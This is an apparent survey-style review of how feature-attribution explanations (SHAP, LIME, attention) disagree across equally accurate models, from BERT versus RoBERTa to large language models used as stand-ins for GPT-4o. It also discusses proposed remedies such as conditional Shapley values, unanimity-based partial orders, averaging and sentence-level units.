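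Average accuracy was 98.4%. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points and agreed on about 99% of predictions. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits and never for weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 splits and for weakly penalised models in 87.

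Researchers often try a range of penalties and average the explanations, so Bensmail also simulated this. Fifty simulated researchers each drew up two shortlists of ten genes, one from a range centred on strong penalties and the other from a range centred on weak penalties. After they set aside 25 genes that models across the whole range relied on, the two shortlists shared only 2.4 genes on average. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the two ranges.

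Redundancy in the inputs is a likely cause. In a synthetic test, duplicating one informative signal was enough to produce several distinct explanations. Replacing the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them eliminated the differences between penalties but also discarded information, so Bensmail does not consider the cause proven.

A second experiment rebuilt a published method for predicting whether tumours resist radiation, and retrained it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. Two of the resulting models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The Jaccard overlap between two models was 0.099 when their explanations were computed on different patients, and 0.108 when they were computed on the same 40. When one model's explanations were computed on two separate groups of 40 patients, the overlap was 0.887, so the disagreement came from the models rather than the choice of patients.

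Some of the difference between BERT's and RoBERTa's explanations may also come from fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, if a study tunes them separately for each model. Repeating the comparison with a few different settings for each model would show how much.

### Identical probabilities from different scores

Bensmail's deep networks, which differed only in seed, suggest another cause, unrelated to redundancy. In most splits, a few of the 100 networks were as accurate as the rest but had SHAP explanations that pointed in roughly the opposite direction. These explanations were for the network's raw score for the tumour class. The LIME explanations, which were for the probability, showed no such group.

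A two-class network produces two raw scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and converts them into a probability:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = \frac{e^{z_1+g(x)}}{e^{z_1+g(x)}+e^{z_2+g(x)}}$$

Adding any function $g(x)$ to both scores leaves the probability unchanged for every possible input but changes the attributions for $z_1$.

Fine-tuned encoders usually have the same kind of output layer, and ordinary training does little to constrain a term added equally to both scores. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the two rows of the output layer are equal and opposite, so the sum of the rows stays at its random starting value, apart from the effect of weight decay. This sum adds the same seed-dependent term to both scores, which doesn't affect the difference $z_1 - z_2$ or the probability. A study that explains the raw score for "positive" could therefore find disagreement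 between BERT and RoBERTa, or between two runs of BERT, that has no bearing on their predictions. Explaining the difference or the probability instead avoids this problem.

### Whether BERT and RoBERTa are one model class

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) surveys 80 papers on equally good models and finds that much of the formal work considers only one model class, one preprocessed dataset, or both. BERT and RoBERTa fit awkwardly into definitions with these limits because, although their architectures are nearly the same, their tokenisers turn the same review into different inputs. Ganesh and colleagues prefer a broader definition that would include both encoders, under which any two models count as equally good if they perform similarly on the chosen measures.

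*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* treats two classes as the same if they can approximate the same functions. Large transformers are so flexible that BERT and RoBERTa would probably count as the same class, and the paper's theorem would then predict no gap between them. But the functions an encoder could represent with arbitrary weights matter less than those fine-tuning reaches from its pretrained weights, and BERT and RoBERTa have different pretrained weights. The paper leaves transformers as an open question.

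Caraker and colleagues added random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights to try to examine models that fine-tuning doesn't reach. The order of neighbouring tokens became unstable in 88% of pairs, compared with 14.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It is doubtful that the noisy models represent the full Rashomon set, as the researchers suggest, because a model belongs to that set only if it performs nearly as well as the best one, and they don't report the noisy models' accuracy.

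### Whether words are correlated in the required sense

Few words are as strongly correlated with each other as the perimeter and area of a cell. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, using the weighted frequencies of 1,000 words. Only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of cases. The most unstable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of just 0.37. Yet the top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of individual posts, and the top three in 91%.

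These results are compatible because a post can contain several words that indicate the same label, even if those words rarely occur together elsewhere. Suppose the training data include positive reviews with only "superb", others with only "moving", and others with both. An accurate model must now output 1 for all of them, so in a review with both words, each has a Shapley value of ½. The model can no longer ignore either word, but their values are tied, so tiny differences between models determine which word ranks first.

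How seriously to take a disagreement depends on its cause. If two words always occur together, one model may give them scores of 1 and 0 while another gives them 0 and 1. If two words have nearly equal scores, their ranking can flip even though the scores barely change. Reporting the raw scores alongside the ranks would distinguish the two cases.

The problem is more general for encoders, because they respond to whole texts instead of counting words. The labels, like the distillation loss, cover only full reviews, so they do little to determine how a classifier responds to the shortened reviews that SHAP uses, whether or not any two words are correlated. That response probably depends heavily on pretraining, which two runs of BERT share but BERT and RoBERTa do not. If so, the explanations of BERT and RoBERTa could differ more than those of two BERT runs, even when all the models label every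 full review identically. One could test this by adding shortened reviews to the fine-tuning data, keeping only those whose sentiment is still clear to human readers. If agreement between the encoders then rose towards the retraining baseline, the lack of shortened reviews in the original data would be a likely cause of the gap.

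## Larger language models: agreement on answers and on reasons

Many people now classify text by prompting a large general-purpose language model with an instruction, such as "answer true or false", instead of fine-tuning a smaller model. This avoids the random steps of fine-tuning, but it makes the retraining baseline impractical, because very few organisations can afford to pretrain such a model twice. Many of these models also run only on their developers' servers, where outsiders can't compute gradients. An analyst who wants to explain GPT-4o may have to explain an open model instead and hope that the result also holds for GPT-4o.

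*Surrogate Fidelity* tests that hope on eleven models: four from Meta's Llama family, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test uses 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions that each come with a short passage. The researchers, who work at Meta, computed each model's log-odds for "true", $\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$, and used leave-one-out to score each segment of the prompt by its effect on those log-odds. A segment is one sentence of the instruction, the question or the passage. The method needs only the probabilities of the few most likely next words, but the study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get even those probabilities from them.

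The measure of agreement is $r^2$, the square of the Pearson correlation. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, which correspond to correlations of 0.85 and 0.67. For attributions, $r^2$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, and the highest value was for two successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases.

Run-to-run noise explains almost none of the shortfall in agreement, since even GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.95 between runs. But the repeated runs used models that were already trained, so they don't measure how much attributions would vary if a model were retrained. Some of the disagreement between, say, Llama and Qwen might also appear between two Llama models trained from different seeds.

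### Holding the answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models agree on answers more than on reasons. It shrinks or reverses, however, when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
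| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

For example, suppose that half the answers are true, and that two models both have average log-odds of 5 on the true answers and −5 on the false ones. Around these averages, each model's log-odds vary independently of the other's, with a variance of 4. The covariance between the models is then 25 and each model's total variance is 29, so $r^2 = (25/29)^2 = 0.74$. Among the true answers alone, $r^2$ is zero. The overall $r^2$ is high only because both models usually get the answer right.

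This effect has little influence on attributions because the 5 or −5 is present both before and after a deletion and mostly cancels. The remaining effect comes from the question, because deleting it moves both models away from the answers they gave. This accounts for most of the 0.175 floor that the study found by shuffling attributions. For passage sentences alone, the floor is 0.017 and the median agreement is still 0.404, so most of the agreement on attributions reflects the content of the sentences.

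The reversal in the last two rows needs more caution because part of the drop to about 0.2 comes from how the questions were selected. Keeping only questions that both models answer correctly removes every case where either model's log-odds have the wrong sign, which leaves less variation in confidence for the models to share. The paper presents these rows as a diagnostic alongside the overall result.

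The level of attribution agreement matters more for whether explanations carry over than its distance from prediction agreement. Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing a substitute model, because pairs that agree more on predictions also tend to agree more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

### Single words, other tasks and other prompts

Sentences are a coarser unit than the words in a BERT explanation. When the researchers deleted single words instead, using a random sample of 10,000 deletions per model, median attribution agreement fell from 0.451 to 0.168, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. The fall was just as large among the open models, whose outputs don't vary between runs, so noise isn't the cause. It may be because a sentence usually still makes sense without one of its words, so deleting a word changes the answer very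 little and each model's small quirks make up more of the score.

The other three benchmarks are WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two options fills a blank; ANLI, where it decides whether one text follows from another; and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions.

| Benchmark | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
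| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so their figures use a generalisation of $r^2$ (the RV coefficient) and are not on the same scale as the others. These figures also depend partly on filled-in values, because the hosted models return only the 19 most likely next words. On ANLI, between 14% and 51% of the label scores were missing. Predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across all settings, but these comparisons pool questions with different correct answers, which favours predictions.

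For a prompted model, the instruction partly replaces fine-tuning, so another question is whether models react alike to a new instruction. The researchers tried ten alternative instructions on 400 ANLI examples. Average prediction agreement rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but a new instruction changed two models' log-odds in almost unrelated ways, with an average $r^2$ of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions agreed at 0.84, had an $r^2$ of only 0.095. A study that compares prompted models should therefore use several wordings of the instruction, much as a study of BERT should use several seeds.

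### Answers that rest on one sentence

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. The researchers looked more closely at Qwen 14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and sorted the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most important sentence 82% of the time. For these questions, a random choice would match GPT-4o's top sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. In the other two thirds, the two models matched 47% of the time.

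The pattern held for all six hosted models, and with Llama 8B as the stand-in. Sorting questions by the stand-in's confidence did not pick out those with better matches. Across the hosted models, the median match was 57% for the questions on which Qwen was most confident and 61% for the rest. A model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

The stand-in answered "true" to more than four fifths of the questions in the top third. The researchers point out that a passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, whereas a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. The Louvain experiments had the same limitation with a class marked by a missing name, and agreement in them was also highest when one word decided the label.

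A stand-in is least useful for explaining mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence in only 40% to 49% of cases, even within the top third.

### Small models standing in for GPT-4o

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They propose explaining a small model as a proxy for GPT-4o, and report that the proxy explanations achieve over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from GPT-4o itself. LIME needs about 1,000 model outputs per explanation, so explaining GPT-4o's outputs for 50 texts directly takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100.

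Fidelity here does not measure whether the two models' word scores are similar. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a simple model $g$ to outputs on shortened versions of a text. Liu and colleagues fit $g$ to the small model and count how often it predicts the large model's label on the shortened texts. They then divide this accuracy by the accuracy of a $g$ fitted to the large model itself. Two explanations can do equally well on this measure and still rank the words differently. Let $s$ and $m$ be 1 if "superb" and "moving" are present, and let a value above 0.5 mean "positive":

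$$g_1 = 0.2 + 0.45\,s + 0.35\,m, \qquad g_2 = 0.2 + 0.35\,s + 0.45\,m$$

Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ give a negative label when neither "superb" nor "moving" is present and a positive label otherwise. If the large model does the same, both have perfect fidelity, even though $g_1$ ranks "superb" first and $g_2$ ranks "moving" first.

Accuracy can also be high because one label is common among the shortened texts. The results on film-review sentences suggest that this matters a good deal. LIME explanations of Qwen 7B correctly predicted GPT-4o mini's labels 86.9% of the time, while those of the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, did so only 12.7% of the time. But there are only two labels, so reversing every prediction from Qwen 0.5B would give an accuracy of 87.3%, slightly better than Qwen 7B's. The reversed explanations of such a poor proxy probably don't identify GPT-4o mini's reasons. More likely, each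 model gives most shortened versions of a sentence the same label, and Qwen 0.5B's usual label is the opposite of GPT-4o mini's. For GPT-4o, the same reversal gives 73.6%, compared with 89.3% for Qwen 7B, so Qwen 7B's explanations do add some predictive value there.

The 90% figure also depends on how models and texts are selected. Liu and colleagues first test each small model on a sample of texts and accept it only if its explanations reach 90% of the target model's fidelity. They then use it only on texts where both models give the same answer. On high-school chemistry questions, Qwen 7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered questions 58.6% of the time, and 73.4% when both models gave the same answer to the original question.

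One of their practical tests is closer to a comparison of rankings. They ranked the worked examples in a prompt by importance and removed the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4% using proxy explanations, and 45.9% by choosing at random. The proxy explanations therefore allowed 92% as many removals as GPT-4o's own, but gave only about two thirds of the improvement over random removal.

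The two studies are compatible because a small model can predict how GPT-4o will label shortened film reviews even when its word scores correlate only moderately with GPT-4o's. Both studies find better results when the models agree on the answer. Liu and colleagues published the models' outputs on all the altered texts, so anyone could fit LIME to two models and correlate their word scores. That correlation is more relevant than fidelity for an analyst who wants to report which words mattered to GPT-4o.

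### Attributions that identify a model's family

Wang and colleagues show that attributions can reveal which model produced them, so attributions don't depend only on the task. They computed Gradient × Input scores for 239 open models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, scoring each question word by its effect on the probability of each answer option. They matched the scores word by word, then compressed each model's scores into a shorter vector by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models.

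On a map of these vectors, models mostly group by family, and fine-tuned versions often lie near the model they came from. Some models group by purpose instead. For example, Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, both specialised in mathematics, lie close together although they come from different families.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether two models have a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. It was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best alternative, which used the models' representations of documents. Only a fifth of the 135 pairs were held out for testing, so the difference amounts to one or two pairs per test. Two thirds of the pairs had no documented relationship, so always answering "unrelated" would be right about 67% of the time.

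This is good evidence that attributions contain something specific to the model, but it can't show how much they also have in common. Write model $A$'s scores as $t + u_A$, where $t$ is the part that all models share and $u_A$ is the model's own part. The classifier receives only the difference between two models' vectors and its absolute value. With $R$ as the random projection, that difference is

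$$R(t + u_A) - R(t + u_B) = R(u_A - u_B)$$

The shared part, $t$, drops out completely, so the classifier would be equally accurate if $t$ made up 95% of every explanation or none of it. Similarly, the map shows which models are closer to each other than to the rest, but not whether all of them are close. An average correlation between unrelated families, computed from the same word scores, would show how close the models are overall.

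### Agreement on attention

Attention patterns agree far more between models than attributions do. For the five open models that ran locally in *Surrogate Fidelity*, the average attention that each segment received had a median $r^2$ of 0.904 between models. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variance in another's attributions. Part of the reason is that attention has no sign, while an attribution's sign shows whether a sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". With the sign ignored, attention explained 20% of the variance, and 12% to 14% for passage sentences alone, so it gives some indication of how much a sentence matters but almost none of which answer it supports.

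With that limit in mind, attention offers something that attribution studies of large models lack, which is a comparison between pretraining seeds. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 models on 850 documents. They averaged the attention that each token received over all heads and later positions, weighted it by the size of what each head passes on from that token, removed the effect of position in the text, and correlated the rankings. The average Spearman correlation between two models was 0.76. For the profiles of two different documents it was 0.01, so the agreement depends on the text. By type of pair, the averages were:

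| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.968 |
| Same family, different size | 0.889 |
| Same model, different pretraining seed | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different laboratory | 0.788 |
| Different laboratory and data | 0.755 |

The seed and size figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that a new seed matters more than a new size. The seed figure combines five small models from Pythia, a series built for research, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and is based on longer stretches of text. For the 410-million-parameter model alone, agreement between seeds was 0.900, about the same as between different sizes of one family. The difference between laboratories is clearer. If 0.900 is also the right baseline for the larger models, correcting for unreliability puts agreement between unrelated laboratories at about 0.755/0.900 = 0.84.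 The laboratory and its data would then make a real but modest difference to attention.

Maiorca and colleagues also give a reason to expect models to agree on more than attention. They used gradients to measure each token's influence on a model's predictions. Across 16 models from six families, each model's influence scores correlated at 0.77 with the average of the others'. Comparing two individual models would give a lower correlation. The scores are also unsigned, and they measure influence on next-word predictions throughout the text, not on the answer to a question. The method resembles gradient saliency, which barely distinguished trained from untrained classifiers on top of BERT.

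They also prove that two models must have similar influence scores if both are smooth and their next-token scores stay close when any single token's embedding shifts slightly. The second condition is stricter than agreement on the original texts, and it rules out cases like the "superb" and "moving" models, which diverge when one word changes. Among models with the same tokeniser, those with closer next-token scores also had more similar influence scores, in line with the theorem.

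The ten Pythia models with different seeds could also provide the missing baseline for signed attributions, but the task would have to be easier than BoolQ, or the models would first need instruction tuning. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Qwen models without instruction tuning had log-odds near zero for both true and false questions, regardless of model size, so there was little for an attribution to explain.

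## Can an explanation belong to the task rather than the model?

An analyst who presents BERT's top-ranked words as the words that matter for film sentiment relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The model predicts sentiment well.
2. The attributions are faithful to the model.
3. Any model that predicts well would use the same words.

Accuracy on new reviews supports the first premise, and erasure tests give some support to the second. Without the third premise, these results show only that one accurate model uses these words.

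The third premise holds for a word that no good model can do without. Let $L^*$ be the lowest loss any model can reach, and $L^*_{-w}$ the lowest loss without access to word $w$. Every model within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best uses $w$ if

$$L^*_{-w} > L^* + \epsilon$$

because a good model that ignored $w$ would show that a low loss is possible without it. The Louvain task with "John" and "James" meets this condition. Without the name, a model can only guess, and every model that Loncour checked ranked the name first. Film reviews mostly don't meet it. Deleting "superb" from every review would probably barely change the best possible accuracy, since reviewers who write "superb" tend to praise the film in other words too.

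A study can check the third premise by deleting the word from all the training and test texts, fine-tuning again, and comparing the loss on texts that used to contain it. If the loss hardly changes, the premise is false for that word. If the loss rises a lot, the premise is more plausible but still unproven, because another encoder might perform well without the word. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, object that this comparison involves two models and so doesn't measure how much either relies on the word. They are right, but the third premise is about what good models need. Even if all good models need a word, it may not rank first in their explanations.

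The conclusion that the words "matter for the task" is also ambiguous. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressors, which are features unrelated to the label that a good model still has to use. For example, a watermark that partly covers the animal in half of all cat photos and half of all dog photos is unrelated to the species, but the best model may need it to correct the pixels underneath. Some researchers therefore count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

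That requirement seems too strict for language. Suppose the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" are equally common in a set of reviews. Each of the three words then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so none of them would count as important, although no model could classify the reviews without them. A safer conclusion is only that the words are useful for prediction in context.

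### True to the model or true to the data

One way to avoid the third premise is to change what the attribution measures. Shapley values require the model's output when only the words in a set $S$ are known, and there are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version ignores the known words when filling in the unknown ones, while the conditional version fills in the unknown ones as they occur in real texts that contain the known words.

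If half the reviews contain both "superb" and "moving" and half contain neither, the three models that rely on "superb", on "moving", or equally on both have an average output of ½. For a review with both words, the conditional output rises to 1 as soon as either word is known, because the other is then certain to be present. The word that comes first gets the whole increase, and each word comes first in half of the orders, so all three models give the words equal shares of the credit, (½, ½). With the interventional version, the model that reads only "superb" gives shares of (1, 0).

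Conditional values restore agreement in this example because they depend only on a model's outputs on realistic texts. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on every such text, their conditional Shapley values differ by at most $2\delta$. The order of nearly tied words can still flip, and BERT and RoBERTa can differ a lot in confidence even when they choose the same label.

The drawback is that "moving" gets half the credit for the output of a model that does not use it. For a model whose output equals the true probability of a positive label, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the share of positive reviews among those containing the known words. The encoder then only estimates a fact about the data, and agreement between BERT and RoBERTa shows only that both estimate it well.

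*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on health records from 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it received credit when they included it in the conditional calculation, because it is correlated with the inputs. It received no credit in the interventional calculation.

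Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional values test the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested two purposes. The first was to show loan applicants how to lower their predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in order, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking because it leaves out features that the model ignores. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs Shapley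 values that are true to the model.

In the second, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because a causal gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlated neighbours. But neighbours that have no effect on the response get credit in the same way, so a high conditional value is a reason to test a gene but isn't evidence that it is a cause.

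An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, made interventional values about as effective as conditional values at finding the causal genes. It took seconds to train, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Conditional values would be even harder to calculate for text, because Chen and colleagues assumed normally distributed inputs, whereas a text study would need a language model to write plausible reviews around the known words. The scores would then also depend on that model's pretraining, although using the same language model for BERT and RoBERTa would keep its influence constant.

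### Ranges over all good models

Fisher and colleagues measure attribution separately for each model and report how much it varies among good models. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its loss when the feature's values come from other examples, divided by its normal loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

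If the minimum is high, every good model relies on the feature, which is the third premise. Analysts can discard the feature with little loss if the maximum is low.

The three models above have zero loss, so a ratio of losses would divide by zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference in loss, which works here. With squared error, replacing the value of "superb" with its value in a random other review raises the loss by ½ for the first model, 0 for the second and ⅛ for the third. The range for "moving" is also 0 to ½, so neither word is indispensable. But replacing both values with those from the same random review raises the loss by ½ for all three models. Good models need at least one of the two words, but not "superb" in particular. Task-level claims about groups of interchangeable words may therefore hold even when claims about single words don't.

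The method doesn't rank the words in an individual review, because reliance is an average over a dataset. Fisher and colleagues can compute the range of reliance for some linear and kernel models, but they call computing it for neural networks, such as BERT, an open problem. Ten fine-tuning runs give only a lower bound on the width of the range. A single run that ignores "superb" would refute the claim that every good model needs the word, but the claim could still be false if all ten runs use it.

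*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that resampling a single dataset changes both the number of good models and the range of reliance. It proposes resampling many times, finding the good models for each sample and reporting the whole distribution of importance values. This gives a more stable answer, but no one can list all the good versions of BERT for even one sample.

### Keeping only what every model agrees on

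*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2021) explains each prediction individually but keeps only statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set, the set of good models. It ranks one feature above another only if that order holds for all of them, and it leaves out features whose sign varies between models. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

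They motivate this with five small neural networks trained on artificial data in which two features play exactly symmetrical roles. The second feature ranked above the first in four networks and in the average attribution (4.65 compared with 3.90), but below it in the fifth network, which had the second-lowest error. The partial order correctly leaves these two features unranked relative to each other, and it places both above the third.

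In a test on census data, Laberge and colleagues considered every random forest containing at least 798 of 1,000 trained trees. For one person with a high predicted income, all the forests ranked education first and marriage second, but they disagreed about the order of age, occupation and working hours. Across the dataset, the method kept 54% of the statements that a single model would give. Every statement it keeps also holds in the average ranking, so the method only removes claims.

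Requiring unanimity seems harsh, because one dissenting model can veto 999 others. Laberge and colleagues defend it partly on the ground that majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose three models give these rankings:

- "superb", "moving", "funny"
- "moving", "funny", "superb"
- "funny", "superb", "moving"

Two of the three models rank "superb" above "moving", two rank "moving" above "funny", and two rank "funny" above "superb", so no single ranking can match all three majorities.

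Full agreement among a few runs is much weaker evidence than full agreement across the whole Rashomon set. If each run independently ranks "superb" above "plot" with a probability of 0.95, ten runs will all do so about 60% of the time, but 200 runs will almost never all do so. A study of encoders should therefore state how many runs it used. The exact method covers only additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few models to be as different from one another as possible, but leave this for future work.

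### Averaging over models

Averaging gives a complete ranking and is easy to do with encoders. It also has a clearer meaning than it might seem to have. Shapley values are linear in the model, so for a fixed definition of absent words

$$\phi\Big(\tfrac1M\sum_m f_m\Big) = \tfrac1M\sum_m \phi(f_m)$$

Averaging several models' SHAP values therefore gives the exact SHAP values of an ensemble that averages their outputs. In the two-word example, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (½, ½), which correctly describes the third model. An average over ten BERT runs may misdescribe each run, but it is a faithful explanation of their ensemble.

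*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000, which gives an idea of how much averaging can help. On one bank dataset, Kendall's τ with the ranking from 10,000 trees was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On a diabetes dataset, it was 0.71 for the single best tree and 0.89 for the best 100. A hundred models won't necessarily be enough for encoders, which can vary in many more ways than small trees.

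Averaging hides disagreement, as with the fifth network in the artificial example, so a study should also report the spread. Averaging also can't remove what the models have in common, such as BERT's pretraining. Adding DistilBERT and RoBERTa helps less than it appears to, because DistilBERT was distilled from BERT and an equal average of the three would lean towards BERT.

### Larger units

Models that disagree about which words matter may still agree about which sentence matters, for example when "superb" and "moving" appear in the same sentence. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues used SHAP values for whole sentences and for tokens to compare pairs of training runs. The table shows the median difference in the Jaccard overlap of the top 25%, in percentage points. Positive values mean the two runs agreed more on sentences than on tokens.

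| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 20 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Medical abstracts | 15 | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Sentences did better in eight of the twelve cases and worse in all four Wikipedia cases, where the task was to recognise a promotional tone. Tone may be spread over so many sentences that none stands out, but the experiment doesn't test this.

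For BERT on IMDB, the two runs had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same top tokens. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of using sentences. In a review with eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs are identical one time in 28, while two random sets of 50 tokens out of 200 are practically never identical. Sentence scores also contain less sampling noise, so some of the gain on IMDB may come from better estimates rather than more similar models.

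Using sentences also loses detail, since an analyst who learns that a sentence matters still doesn't know which word in it does. Readers may not need that detail. When Zafar and colleagues asked people to label IMDB reviews, accuracy was 87% without any highlighting, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* shows more clearly when larger units help. The paper fine-tunes wav2vec2, a speech encoder, with nine seeds on three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, recognising which of 40 people is speaking, and identifying the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, but when the attribution methods scored short slices of the recording, two runs usually shared less than 60% of their highest-scoring fifth of slices.

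Averaging those scores over each spoken word didn't help, even for commands. Removing whole words from the recording and measuring the effect raised agreement considerably, but only for commands. According to the paper, this is probably because the intent of a command depends on particular words, whereas cues to a voice run through the whole recording. Larger units therefore seem to help when they match the units that carry the information and the method removes them whole instead of combining noisy scores for their parts. For film reviews, that suggests deleting whole words or phrases rather than summing token scores.

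### Evidence from image models

Two image studies seem to support opposite answers. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, used one network's attribution map to select the important parts of an image, then showed only those parts to other networks. The maps came from EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, and from ViT, a vision transformer. The table gives the accuracy of two smaller EfficientNets.

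| What the network saw | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Parts selected by soundness saliency on B7 | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Parts selected by soundness saliency on ViT | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Parts selected by Grad-CAM on B7 | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Parts selected by Grad-CAM on ViT | 44.2% | 43.5% |

Soundness saliency searches for a mask that preserves the network's prediction, so its selections work better, as expected. The large losses with Grad-CAM do not show a failure to transfer, because B7 and ViT lost about as much accuracy on their own Grad-CAM selections (20 and 31 points). One network's selections were nearly as useful to the others, even between transformers and convolutional networks. Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data.

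However, the study tests whether the selected parts are sufficient, not whether the networks would have selected the same parts. Suppose two sentiment models call a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "moving", but one is slightly more confident about "superb" and the other about "moving". If a review contains both words, each model can classify it from the other's top word, although their rankings differ. Kadir and colleagues also don't report accuracy with randomly selected parts, so it is unclear how much of each image the networks needed.

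*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* compares the maps themselves. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained six image networks to predict how authentic people found 1,367 AI-generated pictures, with ten runs of each. With LIME, the maps from two runs of the same network had an average correlation of 0.76 to 0.88. Agreement between different networks was low with LIME, and near zero for almost every pair with a method that masks small patches of pixels. They conclude that such maps are only weak evidence about the cues people use.

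This is close to the comparison needed for BERT and RoBERTa, but the gap is probably larger than fine-tuning would produce. The researchers froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small predictor on top, so the ten runs shared nearly everything. The first premise is also doubtful here, because the predictions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.50 to 0.63, out of a possible 0.82 or so. Networks that have each learned part of the answer may well have learned different parts.

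People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, at 0.84. After removing the effect of quality, the predictions of VGG16 and VGG19 had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The two VGG networks had apparently learned to predict quality, and their maps also looked different from the rest.

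In that case, a faithful method should produce different maps. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, architectures "may learn distinct (yet valid) rationales", so agreement between models doesn't always indicate good explanations. This is a good defence of an attribution method against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to describe film sentiment, because if BERT and RoBERTa have different valid rationales, neither ranking alone describes the task.

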